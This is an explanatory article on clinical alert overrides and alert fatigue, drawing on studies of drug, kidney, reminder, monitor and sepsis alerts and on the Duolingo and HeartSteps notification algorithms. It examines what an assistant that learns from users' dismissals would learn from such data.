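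Some of these percentages are based on few cases. Wong and colleagues reviewed only 41 dose overrides, mostly for sedatives. In another of their intensive-care studies, insulin caused the most alerts about exceeding a maximum dose. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* reports that almost 90% of the overrides in that study were appropriate. So "dose alert" may be too broad a category for judging whether people are right to dismiss an alert.

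The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, examined 15 overrides of drug interaction alerts and found none appropriate. Wong and colleagues found 82% appropriate for the same type of alert, apparently in the same six intensive-care units and partly in the same months. Most of the alerts in both studies concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. But Rehr and colleagues called an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm, while Wong and colleagues considered factors such as the patient's heart tracing before treatment. Rehr and colleagues had also selected cases in which the prescriber called the warning inaccurate, a reason that is harder to defend than saying the risk was worth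 taking.

Reviewers on the same team usually agree. Poly and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores this high mean that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

### Harm after an override

Wong and colleagues tested reviewers' verdicts on overrides in intensive care by checking whether patients came to more harm after the overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate. Where the patient had received the drug, reviewers who did not know the verdict looked for adverse drug events (harm caused by a medicine). They found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

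These two figures need some unpacking. Poly and colleagues list the rates for each type of alert:

| Alert type | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Simple average | 16.5 | 2.74 |

The headline figures match the simple average of the five rows, which gives the 41 dose overrides as much weight as the roughly 1,800 drug interaction overrides. The drug interaction rates are therefore a safer guide. They are lower, but the ratio is still almost six to one.

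Most of the harm was also uncertain. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 events as definitely caused by the drug, and 36 were abnormal heart tracings, which some other studies would not count as harm. In the most serious case, a patient's heart tracing was already abnormal on arrival. A prescriber overrode an alert and added a drug that interacted with one the patient took at home. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, but the reviewers concluded only that the combination might have contributed.

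Edrees and colleagues found a smaller difference. When the patient received the drug, an adverse event followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Neither study can prove that the overrides caused the extra harm, because prescribers may take more risks with patients who are already seriously ill. But when Wong and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, the association hardly changed. The two studies suggest that the reviewers were detecting real danger.

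Even so, most inappropriate overrides had no recorded ill effect. At 11.4 events per 100, a doctor who wrongly overrode five drug interaction alerts would more likely than not see no harm from any of them. Doctors will therefore get little evidence from experience that they are dismissing the wrong alerts, and so will an assistant that counts a dismissal as correct whenever nothing bad happens.

### When dismissing most alerts is right

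Good evidence also supports clinicians' decisions to dismiss warnings. PSNet (2019) describes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode about 80% of them, and reviewers considered more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. An assistant that learned from those overrides that allergy warnings are usually unhelpful would be right in general, but wrong in about 4,800 cases (4% of 120,000 overrides).

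*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports even worse alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The researchers reviewed 382 alerts, including some that doctors had accepted, which most studies leave out. Only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient, but 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate.

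| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Appropriate response unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The top row is less reassuring, because doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. They were right about the great majority of alerts because the great majority were irrelevant. Still, they followed 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones, so they could clearly tell the difference some of the time.

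Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting those to be the least useful, and left out drug interactions. The 7.3% therefore doesn't describe the hospital's alerts as a whole. Their reviewers also agreed with each other less than reviewers in most studies, with agreement scores of 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether responses were appropriate. Only 28 alerts were relevant, so changing a few verdicts would noticeably change the 46%.

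EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes an extreme case from a study of kidney alerts for inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital between 2017 and 2018. Prescribers overrode all 37,100 alerts advising a different dose and all 5,095 advising against a medicine altogether. The researchers reviewed 300 of each.

| | Dose change | Avoid medicine |
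|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts shown | 37,100 | 5,095 |
| Override rate | 100% | 100% |
| Alerts judged appropriate | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 90.5% | 76.5% |

If the alerts were appropriate 12.5% of the time, someone who dismissed every alert would be right at least 87.5% of the time. The actual figure was slightly higher, at 90.5%, presumably because doctors sometimes had good reason to continue even when an alert was appropriate.

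Applying the sample's percentages to all 42,195 alerts gives about 4,700 inappropriate overrides in a year. The reviewers found five adverse drug events in their sample of 600, four of them after inappropriate overrides.

Clinicians could ignore alerts like these because the software was bad, even if the danger was real. In the hospital's older system, kidney alerts had been among the most useful. The researchers suspected that the new ones failed because they did not calculate the patient's kidney function or the correct dose, or suggest an alternative medicine, which would leave the interrupted doctor to work out the answer. EHRIntelligence reports that the hospital's technical staff have since changed the alerts so that fewer fire.

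### Overrides as training labels

Suppose an assistant learns from logs like these and treats each override as a label meaning "this alert was bad". At the rates Nanji and colleagues found, 1,000 alerts would produce 733 labels, and about 40% of them, or 293, would be wrong.

The wrong labels would be concentrated in particular types of alert. Only 2% of the labels on duplicate-drug alerts would be wrong, but almost 98% of the labels on overridden kidney alerts would be. A learning system can often cope with many wrong labels if they are scattered at random, because the errors tend to cancel out as data accumulates. Here, more data would make the assistant more confident that people don't need kidney alerts, which is the opposite of what the reviewers concluded.

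Labels from accepted alerts can be wrong too. Park and colleagues first sorted alerts using the hospital's log, which counted an alert as accepted if the doctor did not go ahead with the order. By that measure, 7.7% of accepted alerts were relevant, compared with 7.0% of overridden ones, so the label was almost useless for telling whether an alert was relevant. The patients' records showed that this was because many doctors had dropped an order when the alert appeared and then entered the same order again within 48 hours.

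Park and colleagues then counted these repeat orders as overrides. Of the 21 alerts that doctors had really followed, 13 (62%) were relevant, compared with 15 of the 355 they had overridden (about 4%). Checking what happened after the click turned a nearly useless signal of relevance into a fairly good one.

At Brigham and Women's, every kidney alert had the same label, including the roughly one in eight dose alerts that were appropriate. An assistant trained on those labels could not tell which alerts were appropriate and could learn only to withhold them all.

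Reviews of overrides also set an upper limit on *a*<sub>1</sub>, the share of warranted warnings that people accept. At the rates in Nanji and colleagues' study, prescribers would accept 267 of every 1,000 alerts and wrongly override about 293. Even if every accepted alert was warranted, they would have accepted 267 of 560 warranted alerts, or 48%. This assumes that every inappropriate override dismissed a warranted warning and that the study's two percentages describe the same mix of alerts. For the most severe interactions in Edrees and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 13% (28 of 220).

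An assistant that follows the Cursor example speaks only when it predicts at least a 25% chance of acceptance. If people responded as Park and colleagues' doctors did, accepting 46% of relevant alerts and 2% of irrelevant ones, the assistant would hide any alert with less than about a 51% chance of being relevant. If they accepted at most 13% of warranted warnings and even fewer unwarranted ones, it would hide every alert, including those about drug combinations that hospitals once considered too dangerous to let a doctor override.

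### What else a dismissal can mean

The reasons clinicians give for dismissing warnings suggest that many dismissals are not judgments of the warning itself. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected 177 different reasons from the menus of ten healthcare sites. Many were claims that the alert was inaccurate, but others let the prescriber pass responsibility to someone else, who often could not see that the prescriber had done so.

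Clinicians may override an alert because they already know what it tells them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them break down ibuprofen and similar painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode the alert 60% of the time when the patient had taken such a drug before, and 4% of the time when the patient had not. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts, while those in family and internal medicine overrode 52%, perhaps because the second group sees more patients who have taken these painkillers for years. The study did not assess which overrides were right, and having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe. Even so, an assistant that pooled all these responses would get an average override rate that fits hardly any of the clinicians.

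Sometimes the person has already dealt with the problem, or is about to. Wong and colleagues found many alerts about giving a patient two blood thinners at once. Often the doctor was switching the patient from one to the other, and the software hadn't yet registered the change. The alert was accurate for the order list, but the doctor was right to ignore it. None of these overrides led to an adverse drug event.

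*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows more fully what doctors mean when they dismiss an alert. The study's alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It offered to order a medicine and a blood test, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed 14.6%.

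The most common reason doctors gave was that they would measure the patient's blood pressure again, which accounted for 22.7% of all the alerts. Others planned to review the record or talk to the patient first. These doctors had not rejected the advice, and some probably followed it half an hour later. A doctor who had yet to meet the patient wrote "This field is too early". Another complained, in capitals, that the alert was stopping them from starting the visit. Both comments are about when the alert appeared, not whether the patient needed treatment.

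Some of the doctors were the wrong people to alert. One wrote "Not PCP", meaning not the patient's primary care physician, and another said that specialists were managing the patient's blood pressure. Faulty rules can also send an alert to the wrong person or at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital but also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another alert prompted doctors to check a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished listing them. Dismissing either alert would be sensible, but an assistant that concluded nobody needed the reminder would stop sending it to the person who did.

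The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are themselves unreliable. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, "will monitor" made up 33% of the reasons given, according to Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Slight and colleagues checked 121 otherwise appropriate overrides in which prescribers had said they would monitor the patient, and found evidence of monitoring in only 43. Some of the missing tests may have taken place elsewhere, but they also suspected that some prescribers had picked a reason at random to get past the alert.

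Even a direct complaint about an alert can be mistaken. In Rehr and colleagues' study, clinicians could choose "Inaccurate warning" from a menu of override reasons. Only 22 of 493 clinicians ever did, for 268 of 26,501 overrides. The override was appropriate in 66% of the 93 cases the researchers examined. The figure was 83% for allergy alerts, so these complaints could help a hospital find faulty ones. It was zero for drug interaction alerts, although the sample was small and the criteria strict.

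It is hardest to tell whether a person read the alert at all. One doctor in Samal and colleagues' study typed only "x" in the comment box, apparently to make the alert go away. But a missing explanation doesn't prove that the person paid no attention. In Slight and colleagues' sample, prescribers chose "Other" 80 times without explaining why, and the patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of those cases. In 47, the patient had previously had both drugs together.

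People can also accept an alert by accident. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently ordered a medicine from the alert by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about an unfamiliar blood pressure drug on their medication list, and the doctor cancelled it. An assistant would have counted that order as a success.

The alert also changed what doctors did after they dismissed it. Samal and colleagues' data came from a randomised trial in which only some doctors saw the alert. Those doctors overrode or postponed it about three times in four, but they placed orders in line with its advice in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who never saw it, and their patients' blood pressure fell by more. Doctors placed many of these orders elsewhere in the record system after closing the alert. An assistant that learned only from responses to the alert would have missed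 those orders, and might well have stopped showing a warning that was working.

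## Why do people stop responding to warnings?

A doctor who dismisses an alert and follows its advice ten minutes later has still responded to it. But people also stop acting on warnings they once took seriously, and there are three main explanations.

Habituation means that a response weakens because a stimulus keeps repeating, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock. Overload means that people have too many messages, or too much other work, to give each message proper attention. Discounting, also called the cry-wolf effect, means that people give a source's warnings less weight because they have learned that it is usually wrong, which can be reasonable.

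When a hospital adds a bad alert, its staff see more repetition, more messages and more false alarms at once. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would need to change one of these factors and hold the other two steady.

| Change | Habituation predicts | Overload predicts | Discounting predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate warning repeats often, but the total number of messages stays the same | Response falls | Little change | Response holds |
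| Many different, accurate warnings arrive together | Little change | Response falls | Response holds |
| Warnings become more accurate, but their number and wording stay the same | Little change | Little change | Response recovers once people notice |
| No messages arrive for a week | Response recovers | Response recovers | Response stays low |

Rewording a warning might help against habituation, but it would not help when people have correctly noticed that the warning is usually wrong.

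People can also discount warnings unreasonably. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe probability matching, in which people come to respond about as often as responding is useful. If one alarm in ten is real, they answer about one in ten. The indiscriminate doctors in the earlier example did this and missed 90 of the 100 warranted warnings. Answering a tenth of the alarms makes little sense if people really can't tell them apart. They should answer all of them when a missed danger would be bad enough, and none of them when checking isn't worth the trouble.

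### Reminders in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from habituation, which they call desensitisation. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine or a cancer screening) and about 326,000 drug alerts, which warned of allergies and interactions. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of the drug alerts had hardly any room to fall, so the reminders are more informative.

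Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so an acceptance rate of 20% would become 14% with one more reminder per visit, or 18% if the share of repeats rose by five percentage points.

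Ancker and colleagues worked from each clinician's averages, so the 30% comes from comparing clinicians who typically got more reminders with clinicians who typically got fewer. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were, so the 30% does not measure the effect of adding a reminder to a visit.

The number of reminders accepted also changes much less than the acceptance rate. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. With four reminders and a rate of 14%, the figure is 0.56. Overload could explain this if clinicians only have time to act on a roughly fixed number of reminders. The same pattern could also appear if the fourth reminder were usually less useful than the first three.

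Other results fit the overload explanation less well. Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders, although a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed any one visit was. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues hadn't expected this and suspect it has to do with patients who take many medicines.

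The result on repeats is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. The researchers couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and treated them as a source of overload. But repetition also causes habituation, and a clinician who has learned that repeats are useless might be discounting them. Overload, habituation and learned discounting could each explain the 10% figure.

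Many repeated overrides may not involve fatigue. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders if they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A patient who refuses a flu vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November, so a clinician who remembers the refusal has a good reason to close the second reminder without reading it.

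To test habituation more directly, Ancker and colleagues examined reminders introduced during the study. If novelty mattered, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only six new reminders had enough data, which came from 46 clinicians. Only one followed that pattern, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and it probably became less relevant late in the season as more patients got vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

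This is some evidence against habituation, but six reminders are not many. The median clinician was also already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year and could have become habituated to the pop-up window years earlier, so a reminder with new text may not have seemed new. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden further effects of either kind.

### A decline over 36 weeks

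The best-known evidence for habituation comes from an alert that asked doctors to consider a patient for a clinical trial. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks and found that their response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, each period lasted two weeks and the rate fell from about 50% to 35% over the study. Ancker and colleagues describe the 2.7% as a weekly fall, but that would have taken the rate down to about 19%.

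After eight months of seeing the alert, a doctor still responded to about one in three alerts. If this was habituation, it was slow and far from complete.

Referrals to the trial fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of all alerts, about two thirds of responses led to a referral at the start and only about a quarter did at the end. This suggests another explanation, that doctors referred their most suitable patients early and the alert then kept firing for people who didn't qualify or weren't interested. In that case the alert had become less useful, and it was sensible for doctors to respond less. Embi and Leonard assigned physicians to the alert at random, but we can't tell from a decline among those who received it whether the doctors or the alerts changed.

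The decline was also steeper among community physicians than among university physicians. An assistant that used a single rate of fatigue for everyone would misjudge the rate for both groups.

### Does the number of alerts matter?

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no statistically significant relationship between the number of alerts a physician saw and the share they overrode. If overload explained most overrides, that share should rise with the number of alerts. Over four days, 461 physicians in a teaching hospital system saw 2,455 alerts and overrode 93% of them. The number of alerts a physician saw explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, and Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute.

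That conclusion is too strong. These physicians saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, so few of them can have been overloaded by drug alerts. They also overrode 93% of alerts, so heavier exposure could not have raised the rate much. The statistics are odd too. With 461 data points, a relationship that explained 3% of the variation would be highly significant, but the reported p-value of 0.41 implies about 25 data points, perhaps because the researchers grouped physicians by the number of alerts they saw. A test that small could easily miss a modest effect.

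However, the result is evidence against volume being the main cause of high override rates. These doctors overrode nearly every alert, even though they received barely more than one a day. They may have picked up the habit somewhere with more alerts, or they may have decided that most drug interaction alerts are useless, as reviewers of patients' records have often found.

Some of the evidence on the other side is weaker than it looks. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. If they had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would then override 430 of the remaining 500, which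 is 86%.

Two other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite are more convincing. In one, experts reviewed overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor they found that distinguished the inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that had appeared at the same time. This is better evidence of overload than a high override rate, because it concerns mistakes. The other was a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which the odds that people remembered a message's content were 41% lower for each additional message per week. But remembering a message isn't the same as acting on it, and people who received more messages may have differed in other ways.

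### Long-term use

Alerts often stay in place for years, and much less is known about what happens over that time. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 papers on hospital software that advises clinicians, including alerts. Nearly half of the evidence came from the first six months after a hospital introduced the software. Few papers followed one system at several points in time, and most of those used different methods at different stages and weren't designed to measure change. Newton and colleagues excluded another 196 papers for not reporting how long the software had been in use.

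The review also offers a more favourable reason for falling acceptance. In studies done two to five years after the software was introduced, clinicians often reported weighing its advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two disagreed. They rarely reported doubts about the accuracy of the software's data before the seventh month. If new users accept too much advice because they don't yet know the software's faults, a later decline in acceptance could mean they have become better at using it. But Newton and colleagues compared different systems at different times after their introduction, so the pattern may not hold for any one group of clinicians.

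Newton and colleagues later interviewed Australian junior doctors, some of whom had stopped clicking automatically after making an error or moving to a new role, but the habit tended to come back. One described becoming complacent again once nothing had gone wrong "for a long time". Habituation could explain this pattern if a shock restores the response and repetition weakens it again. Discounting could also explain it if one bad outcome makes a danger seem more likely and months without one make it seem remote.

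### Nurses and bedside monitors

Measuring response times can reveal changes that counting overrides would not, because a nurse who answers every alarm may still answer more slowly. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward.

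The researchers then took potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room and measured how long the nurse took to come or look in. They grouped these by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. A statistical model gave these response times:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---:|---:|
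| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw response times on the ward were less regular than the model's smooth trend. In the noisiest group, which had only 58 alarms, nurses answered half within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group (9.8 minutes). But a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes. The increase in the model came from these very long waits, not from a slower typical response.

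The study can't separate the three explanations, because a patient with 80 useless alarms produces repetition, volume and a bad record all at once. It was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were. But discounting is likely because of how the nurses were notified. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, which gave the room number and the word "monitor" but not what was wrong. A nurse at the other end of the ward who relied on that message had little to judge it by except how often alarms from that room had mattered before.

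A larger study by the same group, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, supports this. The researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients over 551 hours. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. Nurses who had merely stopped hearing the alarms could not have picked out the important ones so well. However, this study may have used the same definition as the earlier one, under which an alarm can count as actionable because a nurse came and did something. If so, prompt visits may have made some alarms look more important than slow visits would have.

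Habituation or tiredness may still play a part. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. New nurses may not yet be used to the noise or know which alarms they can safely ignore.

Medical Xpress (2017) describes a project that reduced alarms from heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators by over 70%, from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour. Four months later, response times had not improved. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of overload, in which fewer alarms should lead to faster responses. Discounting could explain the result if the remaining alarms were no more reliable than before, or if they were more reliable but the nurses had not yet learned this.

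### The same message after a noisy week

None of these studies cleanly separates the three explanations, and different ones probably dominate in different places. But under all three, a person's response to today's message depends partly on the messages they received before it. This is a problem for an assistant that learns from dismissals, because the responses it learns from partly reflect its own past behaviour.

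Suppose a user accepts 30% of an assistant's messages after a quiet week and 20% after a noisy one, whatever the messages are about. The assistant sends 100 reminders about routine meetings, mostly in quiet weeks, and 100 warnings about missed deadlines, mostly in noisy weeks when a lot is going on. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Sent after a quiet week | Sent after a noisy week | Accepted in total |
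|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meeting reminders | 80 (24 accepted) | 20 (4 accepted) | 28% |
| Deadline warnings | 20 (6 accepted) | 80 (16 accepted) | 22% |

The user is equally willing to accept both kinds, but an assistant with a display threshold of 25% would keep sending the meeting reminders and drop the deadline warnings. More data would not help as long as deadlines keep falling in weeks when the assistant sends many messages. The assistant would have to record how many messages it sends and compare reminders and warnings sent when volume was similar.

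The same problem can make an assistant look better than it is. Cursor's accept rate rose when its model began making fewer suggestions. Part of that rise may have come from the model choosing better suggestions, and part from programmers paying more attention because they had fewer to read.

There is a second consequence, for the threshold itself. The rule in the earlier section compares *B*, the gain from a useful message, with *C*, the loss from a useless one. It ignores any harm that a message does to the messages after it. If *D* is that harm, showing a message brings an average gain of *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* − *D*, so the assistant should show it only when

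*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 25% if *D* is zero and 35% if *D* is 0.4. Using the same *D* for every message makes sense if people stop responding because of habituation or overload. If the cause is discounting, a false alarm would do more harm than a correct warning, and a correct warning could make people more likely to respond to the next one.

### How Duolingo spaces its reminders

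The language-learning app Duolingo sends its users a daily reminder to practise, chosen from a pool of prewritten messages. To choose better messages, its engineers used a bandit algorithm, which tries many options at first and picks the most effective ones more often as it learns.

An ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best message and sends it repeatedly, which is a weakness if people get bored. Duolingo analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found that messages were more persuasive when a learner had not seen them before, but that this advantage wore off.

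The engineers therefore lowered a message's score if the learner had seen it recently, and let the score recover with time. They set the rate of recovery with the forgetting curve that Duolingo also uses to estimate how well people remember words. A simple version of such a rule is

current score = usual score − *k* × 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>,

where *d* is the number of days since the learner last saw the message, *k* is the penalty immediately after sending and *h* is the time it takes for the penalty to halve. Say a message has a usual score of 10, with *k* = 5 and *h* = 7 days. Its score is 7.5 a week after it was last sent and 8.75 after two weeks. A message with a usual score of 8 that the learner hasn't seen for months would be the better choice after one week but not after two.

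The message keeps its usual score, and only the temporary penalty changes. Without the penalty, an assistant might treat a learner's boredom at seeing a message for the tenth time as evidence that the message is bad.

Duolingo also judged its reminders by whether the learner completed a lesson afterward, rather than by dismissals. Many learners would have completed one anyway, especially those with a long streak of daily practice to protect, so a message sent mainly to them would seem more effective than it was. To account for this, Duolingo compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

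In a live test, more learners completed lessons more often within weeks, and the algorithm was particularly good at bringing back new learners. The test measured the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the recovery rule contributed. The algorithm decided only which reminder to send, so it could relieve the boredom of seeing one message too often but could not detect that a learner was tired of reminders altogether.

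### The dosage variable in HeartSteps

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, addresses that second problem. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. It can factor in the weather, the user's location and how much they have walked recently.

The design drew on an earlier trial in which 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. At each of the five daily decision points, the app had a 30% chance of sending a suggestion. The suggestions had less effect on people's activity the longer people were in the trial. When people had recently received more suggestions, new ones also appeared to have less effect, and people walked less later on.

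This is better evidence than most of the hospital studies provide, because the app chose at random when to send suggestions. A user who got many in one week got them largely by chance, whereas a nurse who hears more alarms may also have a sicker patient. Even with randomisation, everyone starts with no recent suggestions, so a low recent count partly reflects being new to the app.

Liao and colleagues summarised a user's recent exposure in one number, which they call the dosage. It starts at zero. At each decision point, the algorithm multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the last decision point:

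new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + (1 if the app sent a suggestion, otherwise 0).

If the app sent a suggestion at every decision point, the dosage would climb towards 20. If it sent them at random 30% of the time, the dosage would stay around 6. When the app stops sending suggestions, the dosage halves in 13 or 14 decision points, which is a little under three days. After a week without suggestions, a dosage of 6 would have dropped to about 1.

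The algorithm then uses the dosage to estimate how much sending a suggestion now would reduce the benefit of later ones. This estimate plays the role of *D* in the formula above. The algorithm also estimates how much the suggestion would increase the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. It sends the suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that this gain is larger than the loss, so if it is 70% confident, it sends seven times out of ten. Liao and colleagues warn that an algorithm that considered only the immediate gain might send too many suggestions and do worse overall.

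The probability of sending a suggestion never reaches zero or one, so the app sometimes sends one that it predicts will fail and sometimes sends nothing when it predicts a suggestion would work. A wristband counts the user's steps either way, so the algorithm also learns from the times it sends nothing. An assistant that relies on dismissals has no equivalent of the step count.

The later trial used the algorithm with people who had mildly raised blood pressure. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses the trial's 91 participants as a case study in how to check whether such an algorithm has adapted to individuals or only appears to have done so by chance. The algorithm's choices are partly random and step counts are noisy, so two similar users could get quite different patterns of suggestions.

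Duolingo's penalty in effect models habituation, since it applies to each message separately. The HeartSteps dosage is closer to a model of overload, since it counts every suggestion regardless of content. Neither system tracks whether its earlier messages were right, so neither can model discounting. This matters little for reminders to practise Spanish or go for a walk, which can hardly be false alarms, but an assistant that gives warnings would have to find out which of its past warnings were correct, including those the user dismissed.

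It would also be risky for an assistant to apply the HeartSteps bar to everything it sends. A user who misses a suggestion to walk because recent messages raised the bar can walk tomorrow. But the same raised bar could block a warning about a dangerous dose, even if all the recent messages had been about something else.

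## What do sepsis alerts show when the outcome comes late?

An assistant has to find out what happened after its warnings to learn which were correct. Reviewers can usually judge a drug alert from facts on record when it fired, such as the dose and the patient's kidney function. But a sepsis alert is a prediction, and hours or days may pass before anyone knows whether it was right.

Early treatment can also make a correct alert look wrong. If a doctor gives antibiotics soon enough, the patient's organs may never begin to fail, and the record will look much like that of a false alarm. Hospitals use these alerts anyway because delaying treatment is dangerous. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

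### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it about every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%.

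Only 183 of those 843 patients had gone without timely antibiotics. The alerts for the other 660 were correct, but doctors had treated those patients in time anyway. So about one alert in 38 concerned a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late, which is probably the best estimate from these data of the share of alerts that were warranted.

Epic replied that the hospital's threshold of six was too low, though it was within the range of five to eight that Epic had suggested. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's view that a higher threshold "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". A higher threshold would have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases missed at six.

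In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Probability matching would predict a rate close to the share of alerts that were correct, which was 12% at Michigan. But the two figures come from different places, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Alerts that followed the doctor

A model that seems to predict sepsis may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked for this in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The researchers looked for the first order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis, whether for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen).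 In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

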